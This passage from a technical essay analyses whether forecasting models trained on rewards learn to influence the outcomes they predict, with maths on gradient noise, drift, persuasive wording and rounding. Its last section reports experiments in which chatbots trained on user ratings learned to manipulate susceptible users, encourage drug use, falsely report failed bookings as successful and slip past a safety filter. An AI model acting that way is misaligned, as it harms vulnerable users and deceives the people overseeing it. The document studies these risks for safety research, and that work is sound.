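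Noise also dominates when language models learn from rewards. When noise is much larger than signal, the length of the averaged gradient should fall in proportion to the inverse square root of the batch size. Li and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern for batches of 512 to 8,192 answers. The decline slowed for larger batches, and doubling the batch from 16,384 to 32,768 answers reduced the typical length by 18 percent instead of the expected 29. If the decline slowed because the signal was no longer negligible relative to the noise, the noise scale was roughly 30,000 answers. Li and colleagues caution that gradient length is only an indirect measure of noise, and correlations between examples could also have slowed the decline.

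These figures describe the whole gradient, so they don't show how clear a signal about influence would be. McCandlish and colleagues warn that the gradient's components can have very different noise scales. Suppose a model has two parameters, each with noise of 4.8 per resolution. One gets a push of 0.1 from a remaining forecasting error, while the other gets only the influence push of 0.006. The noise scale of the whole gradient is about 4,600, because the larger push dominates. A developer who measured it might expect a few thousand resolutions to be enough, but it takes 640,000 for the influence push just to equal its noise.

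Once training corrects the error, the same model's noise scale rises to 1.28 million. Such a rise is normal and doesn't indicate influence. McCandlish and colleagues found that the largest useful batch size typically grows at least tenfold during training, partly because the gradient shrinks as the model improves. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) also found that it grew during the training of OLMo, an open language model.

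*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) measures the components separately for a language model that learns to predict several tokens at once. It also corrects for a bias that arises because the average of a finite number of noisy gradients has some length even when the true signal is zero. This bias is severe when the signal is weak. With 10,000 resolutions in the running example, noise alone would give the squared average an expected value of 0.0023, 64 times the true squared push. Without the correction, a developer would seem to find a clear signal even if the influence slope were zero.

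## Does the push accumulate or wash out over a long training run?

A push too small to detect after 10,000 resolutions could still move a model a long way over a longer training run, if moving didn't make its forecasts less accurate. The probability that the model states can't keep moving, because accuracy limits it. In the running example, the central forecast stops at about 0.803, however long training lasts. But a model can also affect an event without making its forecast less accurate, such as by how it words an explanation. The push on that wording can keep accumulating until something else stops it.

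### Push, pull and noise

Let x be the distance of the central forecast above the fixed point. Each resolution changes x by

η(μ − kx + noise).

Here μ is the steady push from influence, and k is the pull of accuracy per unit of displacement. The noise has mean zero and standard deviation σ, and η is the learning rate. In the running example, μ is 0.006 and σ is 4.8.

Without a pull, the push moves the forecast by ημN over N resolutions, and the noise typically moves it by ησ√N. These are equal when N = (σ/μ)², which is the same 640,000 as before. The learning rate η cancels, so it affects how far the forecast moves but not how many resolutions the push takes to overtake the noise.

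With a pull, the forecast rises only until kx equals μ. The average displacement therefore stops at μ/k, and it covers most of that distance in about 1/(ηk) resolutions. The noise never stops, but the pull keeps undoing its earlier effects. Each update multiplies the existing variance of x by (1 − ηk)² and adds η²σ². For small steps these balance when the forecast wobbles around its average with a standard deviation of about

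σ√(η/(2k)).

This is the one-parameter case of a standard result. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) models training near a good solution as an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a spring-like pull toward a centre. The variance of the walk is proportional to the learning rate and falls with a stronger pull or a larger batch. *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD* (2026) proves that training with a constant learning rate approaches such a process as the rate goes to zero. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) reports that the simple variance formula fails at large learning rates, but at the rates used below, its error is 0.1 percent or less.

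The table uses k = 1.96, a value derived in the next part. The learning rates in the table apply directly to the forecast, so they cannot be compared with the rates developers use for a language model's weights.

| Learning rate | Resolutions to settle | Average displacement | Typical wobble | Chance that the forecast is above the fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 510 | 0.003 | 0.077 | 52% |
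| 0.0001 | 5,100 | 0.003 | 0.024 | 55% |
| 0.00001 | 51,000 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 66% |
| 0.0000016 | 320,000 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 84% |
| 0.0000001 | 5.1 million | 0.003 | 0.0008 | Over 99.9% |

At a high learning rate, the forecast reaches its average displacement within hundreds of resolutions, but the wobble hides it. Lowering the rate makes the displacement easy to see, but it then takes millions of resolutions to develop.

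An analyst could also average the forecast over the whole run. The standard error of that average is about σ/(k√N), so the displacement is two standard errors from zero after 2.56 million resolutions at any of these learning rates. After 256 million, it is 20 standard errors from zero but still 0.003, because more data reduce only the standard error.

The pull also makes the effect of earlier pushes fade, whereas without it they would all persist. If readers began to react against forecasts instead of following them, the displacement would therefore change direction after roughly another 1/(ηk) resolutions.

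### How far can a stated probability move?

The size of the displacement follows from the two terms of the gradient. If the forecast is x above the fixed point p*, the event probability is p* + εx. The accuracy term is then −2(1 − ε)x and the influence term is ε(2p* − 1) + 2εx. Together they give

ε(2p* − 1) − 2(1 − 2ε)x.

The first part is the steady push μ. The second is the pull, with k = 2(1 − 2ε), or 1.96 at a slope of 0.01. It is slightly weaker than the accuracy term alone because the influence term grows as the forecast moves away from 0.5. Setting the sum to zero gives the ceiling on the displacement:

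x = ε(p* − 0.5)/(1 − 2ε).

For a fixed point of 0.8:

| Influence slope | Displacement | Forecast | Event probability at that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.8003 | 0.8000003 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.803 | 0.80003 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| −0.12 | −0.029 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

The last row uses the slope from the hypothetical Congress example, where a high forecast keeps the leader's supporters at home. A forecaster trained on influence would understate the leader's chance by about 3 points. This would bring out a few more supporters and make the leader slightly more likely to win.

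The event's probability changes much less than the forecast does. It changes by the slope, ε, times the forecast's displacement, so for weak effects the change grows with the square of the slope. At a slope of 0.01, the reward for influence causes about three additional events per 100,000 cases and raises the average score by only 0.000009.

The formula requires a slope below 0.5. Above that, the expected score has no peak between 0 and 1, so the best forecast is 0 or 1. With a fixed point of 0.8, the best forecast already reaches 1 at a slope of about 0.29.

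Perdomo and colleagues give an equivalent result for their biased coin. Suppose the coin's own bias is b and the forecast shifts the probability of heads by ε times the forecast's distance from one half. The accurate forecast is b/(1 − ε) away from one half, and the best-scoring forecast is b/(1 − 2ε) away. Subtracting the first from the second and rewriting b in terms of the fixed point gives the ceiling above. They also prove a general limit on the distance between the two forecasts. For the Brier score, this limit equals the slope, so it allows a displacement of 0.01 where the exact answer is 0.003.

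Oesterheld and colleagues derive bounds that are closer to the exact values. Their distances combine the errors on both outcomes, so dividing by √2 gives the error in a single probability. In those units, a best-scoring forecast differs from the event probability by at most ε times the forecast's distance from 0.5, which is at most ε/2. It differs from the fixed point by at most ε/(2(1 − ε)). For a slope of 0.2, the limits are 10 and 12.5 percentage points.

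In simulations of yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the worst cases reached these bounds for slopes up to 0.5. Above 0.5, the largest errors shrank, because forecasts must stay between 0 and 1 and the event follows the forecast more closely.

They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated ways the world might respond. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the true probabilities and 0.15 away from the fixed point. Those errors are much larger than 0.003, but the influence was also much stronger: their fitted lines imply an average strength of about 0.56 on a scale comparable to the slope, more than 50 times the running example. The simulations also assume that the forecaster finds the best-scoring forecast exactly, so they show where training could end up but not how quickly it would get there.

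The scoring rule somewhat affects the ceiling but hardly changes the signal-to-noise ratio. Under a logarithmic score, the forecast error at 0.8 would be about 0.0022 instead of 0.0030. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for two outcomes, some proper scoring rules make the error as small as the designer likes. The rules they construct do this by penalizing mistakes exponentially more as the forecast increases. For a slope of 0.2, a rule that keeps the error below about 0.7 percentage points must penalize a mistake near two thirds roughly 11 times as heavily as the same mistake near one half. Keeping the error below 0.07 points raises that ratio to about 17 billion, and a model trained on such a score would learn very little about events with probabilities near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

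### Wording and other unpenalised channels

The ceiling exists because exaggerating makes a forecaster less accurate. Suppose the exercise app also explains each forecast in a sentence. "You have kept this up for three weeks" may make a user more likely to exercise than "your record suggests you will probably manage it", even when the number is the same. If the model learns the effect of its wording and states the new probability honestly, it loses no accuracy.

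An honest forecast of an event with probability q has an expected score of

−q(1 − q).

The score rises as q moves away from 0.5, with a slope of 2q − 1. When q is 0.8, any wording that makes success more likely raises the score. The accuracy term does not counteract this push, because it corrects the forecast's number but doesn't affect its wording. The push grows slightly as the event becomes more certain.

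For a user with a 20 percent chance of exercising, the same push favours discouraging wording, since a more certain failure scores better too.

To compare the two channels, suppose the app's wording ranges from 0, neutral, to 1, the most encouraging sentence it can write, and that moving from 0 to 1 raises a user's chance from 0.80 to 0.81. A slope of 0.01 for the stated probability is equally strong, since announcing 1 instead of 0 would also raise the chance by one percentage point. But the app can exaggerate the stated probability only slightly before the lost accuracy outweighs the gain from influence, while encouraging wording doesn't make the forecast less accurate. Fully encouraging wording with an honest forecast raises the expected score by 0.0061, about 660 times the gain from the best-scoring exaggeration.

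Suppose also that the wording varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 on this scale. The push and the noise are then the same as in the running example. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and each forecast scored on its own outcome, the average movement and typical random movement are:

| Resolutions | Stated probability | Wording, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 640,000 | 0.003, with a wobble of 0.008 | 0.04, with random movement of 0.04 |
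| 6.4 million | 0.003, with a wobble of 0.008 | 0.38, with random movement of 0.12 |
| 16 million | 0.003, with a wobble of 0.008 | 0.96, with random movement of 0.19 |

An app with a million users would collect 16 million resolutions in 16 days. A news forecasting service that collects at most 480,000 resolutions a year would need over 33 years to collect as many.

The effect on users stays small in this example because the assumed wording can raise their chance by only one point. The drift stops when the model runs out of more effective wording or when users stop responding to it. If much more effective wording exists, or if the model can choose what advice to give, the score itself does not limit the effect to one point.

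This also assumes that wording has a separate, consistent direction in the model's parameters. A sentence that encourages one user may annoy another, and these opposite effects would cancel, as they do for stated probabilities.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose a different kind of score that would remove this reward. It uses an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it brings about. For a yes-or-no event, one such estimate needs two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, that have the same probability and follow the same forecast. The score

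−(r − y₁)(r − y₂)

averages −(r − q)², so every honest forecast averages zero, whether the event is nearly certain or a coin toss. Persuasive wording then earns nothing. The exercise app could approximate this by pairing similar users who receive the same message, but a newspaper couldn't do it for a bank that either fails or survives once.

### Choosing between several honest forecasts

The bank example has another channel for influence that training doesn't penalise. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all honest because each is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the probability it produces. A forecaster can therefore choose among them without losing accuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a strictly proper score never favours a fixed point that lies between others, so with two outcomes the best-scoring one is always the lowest or the highest.

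Small gradient steps can't jump from one fixed point to another, so the final forecast depends on the starting one. Suppose a service makes forecasts for many similar banks, all with the response curve from that example. Under supervised retraining, forecasts that start below 60 percent fall to 10 percent and those that start above it rise to 90 percent, because at 60 percent the event probability moves more than the forecast does.

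If training also contains the influence term, the dividing line drops to about 52 percent. A forecaster that starts at 55 percent would settle at 10 percent under supervised retraining, but a policy gradient with separate outcomes would push its forecast upward. On this curve, the push would continue past 90 percent until the model forecasts a run with 100 percent probability, when the real chance is about 95 percent.

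This requires the outcome to respond strongly to the forecast, since a forecaster with weak influence has only one fixed point. A process that compares whole models, or a model that searches for the best forecast, could also jump from one fixed point to another without passing through the inaccurate forecasts in between.

### What training software does to a small push

So far each update has been a simple step of size η. Real training adds several other operations, which affect a small steady push in different ways.

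Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run. *Straight to Zero* (2025) argues that reducing it linearly to zero works best for language models. For a stated probability, this shrinks the wobble without changing the ceiling, so the displacement remains and is easier to detect. In a channel without a pull, linear decay reduces the total movement from the push to half of what it would be at a constant rate, and the random movement to 58 percent. The push's effect is therefore about 13 percent smaller relative to the random movement.

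Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves a related result for supervised training on data that the model influences. With a constant learning rate, his bound on the remaining error is roughly proportional to the rate. The error disappears if the rates shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. Without a pull, such a schedule would keep the random movement finite but let the push accumulate without limit. A single run whose rate ends at zero doesn't have this problem, but a service that restarts the schedule for every new version adds more drift each time.

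*Weight decay* shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each update. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) shows that under AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, this makes each weight a moving average of past updates, so old pushes fade. According to *Straight to Zero*, the average covers roughly the last 1/(ηλ) updates, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, typically 0.1 for language models. At a learning rate of one in a million, which is common in reinforcement learning, that is 10 million updates. Weight decay therefore limits drift in principle but hardly slows it during a run of a few thousand updates.

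A measurement from ordinary pretraining gives some idea of how these forces can compare. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) separates changes in the overall size of a small language model's weights into a learning signal, weight decay and noise. While the weights were growing, the learning signal's share was 88 to 94 percent and noise was small. Later, weight decay dominated. With a push from weak influence, by contrast, noise would be hundreds of times as large as the signal in each resolution.

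A penalty for moving away from the starting model usually limits drift much more strongly. The light penalty considered earlier, with a weight of 0.001, balances the push from influence at a displacement of 0.015. It has little effect on a stated probability, whose displacement falls from 0.0031 to 0.0025 if the starting model was honest. But it stops the wording from drifting past 0.015, when it could otherwise have reached the end of the scale. This limit holds only as long as the developer keeps comparing with the same starting model. If each release becomes the starting point for the next, the wording can move another 0.015 every time.

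AdamW builds on Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's gradients by their typical size. In the running example, that size is almost entirely noise, so the push moves the weight by an average of η/800 per update when each update uses one resolution. Averaging 10,000 resolutions in each update raises this to η/8. Adam divides the push, pull and noise on a given weight by the same number, so the balance between them stays about the same. It mainly changes how far weights move relative to each other. A weight with small gradients takes steps of about the same size as any other, so weak gradients alone don't protect a channel.

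Clipping, which cuts very large updates down to a maximum size, can slow the push from influence and also add a push of its own. In the simplified example with forecasts of 0.75 and 0.85, rare large updates balance frequent small ones when there is no influence. Capping each update at a size of 5 breaks this balance and makes the average update +0.32, about 53 times the push from influence. Like GRPO's division by the standard deviation, this makes forecasts more extreme.

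This bias mostly disappears if the developer clips the average update from a large batch instead of the update from each resolution, because the average has a nearly symmetric distribution and rarely reaches the limit. PPO and GRPO use another form of clipping, which limits how much training can change the probability of an answer within one round of updates. Each round measures that change from the current model, so a slow drift can continue across rounds.

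### Can rounding erase the push?

Computers store model weights with limited precision, so a very small update may leave the stored number unchanged. A common format, bf16, keeps about eight significant binary digits. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) calculates that near a weight of size |w|, ordinary rounding hides changes smaller than about |w|/256. In its tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, only 0.4 to 0.5 percent of the weights used to generate answers changed at each training step.

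This can stop a steady push unless the developer keeps a more precise copy of the weights. Many training systems keep one and use the bf16 version only to generate answers. Updates then add up in the precise copy until the rounded weight changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives the example of a weight of 0.01, which needs about 13 updates in the same direction to reach the next rounded value. If each update reflected a single resolution from the running example, the noise alone would typically cover that distance in about 170 updates, while the push alone would take about 10,000. Rounding delays both but doesn't cancel either. According to *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, the model that generates answers reflects training from 50 to 150 steps earlier, a short delay compared with the time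 a weak push needs.

Without a higher-precision copy of the weights, rounding permanently erases small updates. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) studies this in models that control robots. Rounding erased 79 to 99 percent of updates at a learning rate of 0.0001, and 96 to 99.95 percent at 0.00001. It can also erase weight decay, which would otherwise help limit how far a push accumulates.

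Even then, some of the push may survive, because rounding applies to the push and the noise together. Random updates occasionally move a weight to the next stored value, and a steady upward push makes moves up slightly more common than moves down. If updates follow a bell curve, about 43 percent of the average push survives when the gap between stored values is four times the updates' standard deviation, but only 0.2 percent survives when the gap is eight times.

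*bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* recommends stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that make the stored weight correct on average. This keeps the generating model closer to the trained one and preserves the average of any small push, including one toward influence.

The number of unchanged weights is a poor guide to whether a model has drifted. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that 36 to 92 percent of weights were unchanged in bf16 after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6 to 18.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning. The models trained with reinforcement learning still learned from their rewards through the weights that did change.

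### When retraining feeds a forecast's effects back into the model

Supervised retraining contains no reward for influence, but a forecast can still affect later ones through the outcomes it changes. Hardt describes this with a simple recursion. Let s be the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, which he calls the *stable signal*, and let β be the feedback coefficient. If fₜ is the forecast in round t, the next one is

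fₜ₊₁ = s + βfₜ.

When β is between −1 and 1, repeated retraining leads to the fixed point

s/(1 − β).

The feedback coefficient plays the same role as the influence slope. In the running example, the event probability is 0.792 plus 0.01 times the forecast. If a model starts by forecasting 0.792, the event probability becomes 0.79992. Retraining on those events moves the forecast to 0.79992, and the next round brings it within a millionth of 0.8. With a coefficient of 0.01, feedback therefore enlarges the stable signal by about 1 percent before the growth levels off.

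The final forecast is accurate, unlike the 0.803 that a reward for influence produces, but this ordinary feedback affects events much more than that reward does. Compared with a forecast of zero, publishing 0.8 raises the event's probability by 0.008, while the reward for influence adds only 0.00003. If the neutral forecast is 0.5, as in Perdomo and colleagues' coin example, publishing 0.8 raises the probability by 0.003, which is still about a hundred times as much as the reward adds. So when influence is weak, most of a forecast's effect comes from people reading it, whatever the training method.

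Under Perdomo and colleagues' general condition for retraining to settle, the world's sensitivity to the model must be less than γ/β, where γ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum and β limits how fast its gradient changes (this β is not Hardt's coefficient). Both numbers are 2 for the Brier score, so the influence slope must be less than 1 in absolute value. Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the fixed point by at most the size of the slope. With a slope of 0.01, one round removes at least 99 percent of the distance, while with a slope of 0.9 that takes at most 44 rounds.

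Strong feedback also enlarges the stable signal much more. Hardt describes a platform that recommends videos according to predicted watch time, which makes people watch those videos for longer. With a coefficient of 0.9, repeated retraining multiplies the stable signal by ten. He shows that penalizing large predictions can make retraining converge even when the coefficient is above 1. The resulting predictions are too low to be accurate, but they still rank the videos by the stable signal when the coefficient is the same for every video.

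If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In Hudson's intensive care example, a high forecast of death triggers extra care. If a model forecast 90 percent for many such patients, they would get extra care and only 20 percent would die. After retraining on those results, the model would forecast 20 percent, similar patients would not get the extra care, and 90 percent would die. Perdomo and colleagues use a similar example in which the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

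## Can a few easily influenced cases outweigh many that barely move?

The calculations so far mostly assume the same influence slope for every question, but real slopes probably vary widely. An average slope of 0.01 could mean that every forecast in a service has a slight effect, or that a few have a large effect and the rest have none. If the model can recognise the influential few, training may need far less data than it would if every slope equalled the average.

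### What an average of 0.01 can hide

Suppose 2.5 percent of a service's questions have a slope of 0.4, the slope of the hypothetical bank curve at a forecast of 10 percent. The other questions have a slope of zero, so the average slope is 0.01. Everything else is the same as in the running example.

If the model can't tell the two kinds of question apart, only the average matters, and the push is two standard errors from zero after 2.56 million resolutions. If it can tell them apart, the same formula with a slope of 0.4 gives 1,600 resolutions of responsive questions. Since one question in 40 is responsive, the service has to resolve 64,000 questions in total, one-fortieth as many.

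When the model treats all questions alike, each responsive question comes with 39 others that add noise to the same parameter but no push. The saving comes from avoiding that noise by using a parameter that changes only the responsive forecasts.

Let a be the responsive group's share and N₁ the number of resolutions that its slope requires. A model that can't single out the group needs N₁/a² resolutions in all, while one that can needs N₁/a. Singling out the group therefore reduces the total by a factor of 1/a. The average slope is 0.01 in each row below.

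| Share of questions that respond | Their slope | Responsive resolutions needed | Resolutions needed in all | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 2.56 million | 2.56 million | None |
| 25% | 0.04 | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 times |
| 10% | 0.1 | 25,600 | 256,000 | 10 times |
| 2.5% | 0.4 | 1,600 | 64,000 | 40 times |

The news forecasting service that would need more than five years to collect 2.56 million resolutions could collect 64,000 in about seven weeks.

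Training also ends at a different forecast if the model can distinguish the responsive questions from the rest. A model that treats all questions alike settles at a forecast of 0.803, which raises the average event probability by 0.00003. On questions with a slope of 0.4, the loss of accuracy is too small to stop the forecast from rising, so a model that can distinguish them would end up forecasting 1. Those events would then happen 88 percent of the time instead of 80. This would raise the average probability over all questions by 0.002, about 65 times as much as when the model treats them alike, even though the average slope is the same.

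### What the model needs in order to single them out

The input must contain something that marks the responsive cases. For forecasting questions this may be easy, because the text of a question shows whether it concerns tomorrow's temperature or a run on a bank. The model's own estimate can also mark them. In the Wisconsin example, a student's usual forecast shows how near they are to the cut-off. If 5 percent of students are near it and the label's true effect is 5 percentage points, training needs about 44,000 students in all, compared with 880,000 for a model that adjusts every student's forecast together.

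An imperfect marker can still help, but false alarms greatly reduce the saving when responsive cases are rare. The saving is now 1/a times the fraction of responsive cases that the marker catches, times the fraction of marked cases that are responsive. Suppose a marker catches 75 percent of the responsive questions and wrongly marks 1 percent of the others. The others are so numerous that a third of the marked questions are false alarms. The saving falls from 40 times to about 20, and the service needs about 130,000 resolutions.

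The model must also vary its answers on the responsive questions. If its exploration spread is 0.05 in general but only 0.01 on those questions, it needs 40,000 resolutions of responsive questions, or 1.6 million resolutions in all, which eliminates most of the reduction in resolutions.

A learner's general ability may matter too. Krueger and colleagues note that a learner may not pursue an incentive that is present, meaning that some behavior would improve its performance, because of limited capacity, too little data or chance. In their simulated news recommender, selection between models increased the shift in users and their interests only among learners that predicted clicks with more than 60 percent accuracy.

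### Models that learned to target susceptible users

The most direct experiments on uneven influence concern chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. They called a user "gameable" if harmful behavior could win that user's approval.

Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had already been trained for safety. In each round, it talked with users played by a second language model, which rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot on these conversations with KTO, a method that learns from individual examples marked good or bad, and repeated the process with the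 updated model.

They built four settings:

- In therapy-talk, users discuss a problem such as gambling or drug use with a chatbot therapist.
- In booking-assistance, the chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool always fails and the user can't see the error.
- In action-advice, users ask whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time.
- In political-questions, users ask about politics and prefer answers that match their own views.

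When every user was gameable, harmful behavior appeared in all four settings within a few rounds. The therapist encouraged drug use, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Problematic behavior also rose in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

To test the effect of a susceptible minority, the researchers divided the users in therapy-talk into two groups. Gameable users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, and their background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The others wanted the chatbot to discourage the habit, and their notes described them as independent. The researchers then reduced the share of gameable users in steps, down to 2 percent. Even then, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in gameable users while giving the others appropriate advice.

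A forum post about the work, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, reports almost no difference in how harmfully the model treated gameable users as their share changed. It suggests that the absolute number of examples matters more than the fraction, just as a language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5 percent of its training data. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, where a model that recognises the responsive group needs 1,600 resolutions from that group whatever its share, which only affects how long they take to arrive.

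Williams and colleagues' method of choosing examples probably gave the few gameable users more weight in training. In each round, they sampled 160 conversations per environment and kept the ten rated highest and the ten rated lowest. If 2 percent of the users were gameable, about three of the 160 conversations would involve them, and if all three earned top ratings, they would make up nearly a third of the positive examples. Choosing a forecaster's training examples this way by Brier score would give easily influenced cases much less extra weight, because the best-scoring examples would mostly be high forecasts whose events happened to occur.

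### How obvious must the marker be?

Williams and colleagues also tested different markers, with gameable users making up half the population. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

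In another version, the two groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell which group a user belonged to only from the conversation that followed. It still learned to distinguish them, but made many mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with the others.

Those error rates would be a serious problem if few users were susceptible. If only 2.5 percent were, more than nine in ten of the users the model targeted would not be susceptible. By the rule for imperfect markers, the saving would be only about 2.6 times instead of 40. The researchers also expected the error rates to change with the share of gameable users, since a model that can't tell whether a user is gameable gains less from harmful behavior when few users reward it.

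### Attempted remedies

Mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training reduced the harmful behavior only slightly, even when it made up as much as 75 percent of the data. The added data did improve scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Those tests were already poor at finding targeted harm. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on tests of flattery and toxicity.

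As a second remedy, the researchers used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions, including one with a long list of principles and one that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In booking-assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

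In therapy-talk, the filter identified most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful. According to the forum post, answers that were slightly worse but passed the filter got higher ratings than better answers, and the model extrapolated from them to extreme behavior. The filter eventually blocked almost all of the model's conversations. This could hardly happen if 98 percent of users were getting good advice, so the test probably used mostly gameable users. It therefore doesn't show how well a filter would work against harm to a small minority.

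### Later experiments

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used GRPO instead of KTO, with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users. In each run, they used 600 user messages and sampled five answers to each.

GRPO would cancel the influence term for forecasts that share an outcome, but here each answer received its own rating, so the term did not cancel. Many models learned to treat gameable users worse. The difference in treatment tended to shrink with model size in the therapy setting (rank correlation −0.84) and to grow with size in the advice (0.81) and political (0.72) settings.

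The researchers then changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy setting. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. The correlation came close to the therapy result only after they also stated the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at exploiting subtle signs, such as a user who seems to want approval. If this holds for forecasters, a more capable model could find the easily influenced cases from subtler signs.

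Eshuijs and colleagues also found that safety training can protect against such learning. GRPO reinforces only answers the model already produces, and a safety-trained model rarely produces harmful ones. Two models without safety training became about as exploitative in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models. A forecaster would probably not have this protection, since safety training doesn't teach it to avoid saying 0.85 instead of 0.80.

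This follow-up supports the general finding with a second training method, but it doesn't test the 2 percent result, because half of its users were gameable. Both sets of experiments also relied on language models to play the users.

Evidence from real users is more limited. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a model trained partly to earn "Love" reactions began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!" The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent in the most strongly optimised version. The model could acquire this general habit without identifying a susceptible group of users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with the AI assistant Claude in which the user risked losing autonomy. It has no ratings for other answers the model could have given at the same point, so it can't show how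 much an answer's content changed the user's reaction.

### From approval to forecast scores

Like Cursor's Tab model, the chatbots in these experiments were rewarded directly for users' reactions, whereas a forecaster gains from influence only indirectly. The chatbots' effect on gameable users was also large, and their ratings had little noise. Williams and colleagues averaged the possible scores from 1 to 10, weighting each by the probability the simulated user gave it, which removed much of the luck in a single rating. A forecaster is scored on a single outcome of 0 or 1. Even with a slope of 0.4, the forecast's usual variation changes the event's probability by only 2 percentage points, while the outcome has a standard deviation of 40 points.

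The chatbot results therefore show that a language model can learn to treat a small group differently when the reward for doing so is strong. They don't show that it would find a group of forecasts with a slope of 0.4, and they are even weaker evidence about smaller slopes. The closest parallel is a personal forecasting app that can influence users through the wording of its explanations.

### Why rare cases may still have little effect

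A small group of responsive questions supplies few resolutions. Suppose 2.5 percent of the roughly 2,600 questions in a *FutureWorld* run had a slope of 0.4 and each forecast had its own outcome. There would then be 65 responsive resolutions, and the push would be 0.4 standard errors from zero. If one question in a thousand were responsive, a service would need 1.6 million resolutions to collect 1,600 responsive ones. That would take the news service more than three years.

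The common cases can also limit how far the rare forecasts move, because they share parameters. Suppose an update that raises the responsive forecasts by one point also raises all the others by a fifth of a point, and no other parameter can undo this. The other forecasts then become less accurate, and there are 39 times as many of them. The responsive forecasts stop at about 0.87, where the two effects balance, instead of continuing to 1. If the others rise by half a point instead, the responsive forecasts stop at about 0.81.

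There is evidence from other kinds of training that models can neglect a minority altogether. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses recommender systems that fill in missing ratings by comparing users. When a small group has unusual tastes and the system has few ratings for the items they like, it may not learn those tastes and may give them poor recommendations. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) studies language models trained on web text mixed with a smaller dataset full of facts. If the smaller dataset's share is below a threshold that depends on the model's size, the model may gain nothing from it.

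The second finding seems to conflict with the view that only the absolute number of examples matters. The difference may be how much the model has to learn. Thousands of separate facts compete for a small model's limited capacity, whereas "raise the forecast when the question is about a bank run" is one simple rule that every example supports. A large model probably has room for such a rule even if it applies to few questions. It would have more trouble if every responsive question needed a different adjustment.

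Developers may also remove responsive questions from the training data, either deliberately or because they are hard to score. If half were removed, a model that can recognise the rest would need about 128,000 resolutions in total instead of 64,000, and a model that can't would need four times as many as before. But a filter might remove only the obvious cases and miss subtler ones, as happened with the booking assistant.

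### When is the average slope good enough?

The average is a safe summary if the model has no way of telling responsive questions from the others. It is also safe if the slopes are similar. With slopes of many sizes, the largest possible saving is

(average of the squared slopes)/(average slope)².

If half of the questions have a slope of 0.005 and half have 0.015, the average squared slope is only 1.25 times the square of the average slope, so treating them all as 0.01 makes little difference. In the example with a few strongly responsive questions, the ratio is 40. An average slope near zero is especially unreliable, because self-fulfilling and self-defeating cases cancel only while the model treats them alike.

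For news questions, the average is probably less misleading than the factor of 40 suggests. Bank runs and close elections are easy to recognise, but few of them resolve each year, and a separate adjustment for each type would leave even fewer examples to learn from. The exercise app is more worrying because a user's messages and history could show whether they tend to follow its forecasts. If 2.5 percent of its million users had a slope of 0.4, the app would collect 25,000 responsive resolutions a day. It would reach the required 1,600 in about an hour and a half of forecasts, instead of the three days that the average slope implies.

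## How could the push be measured in a working system?

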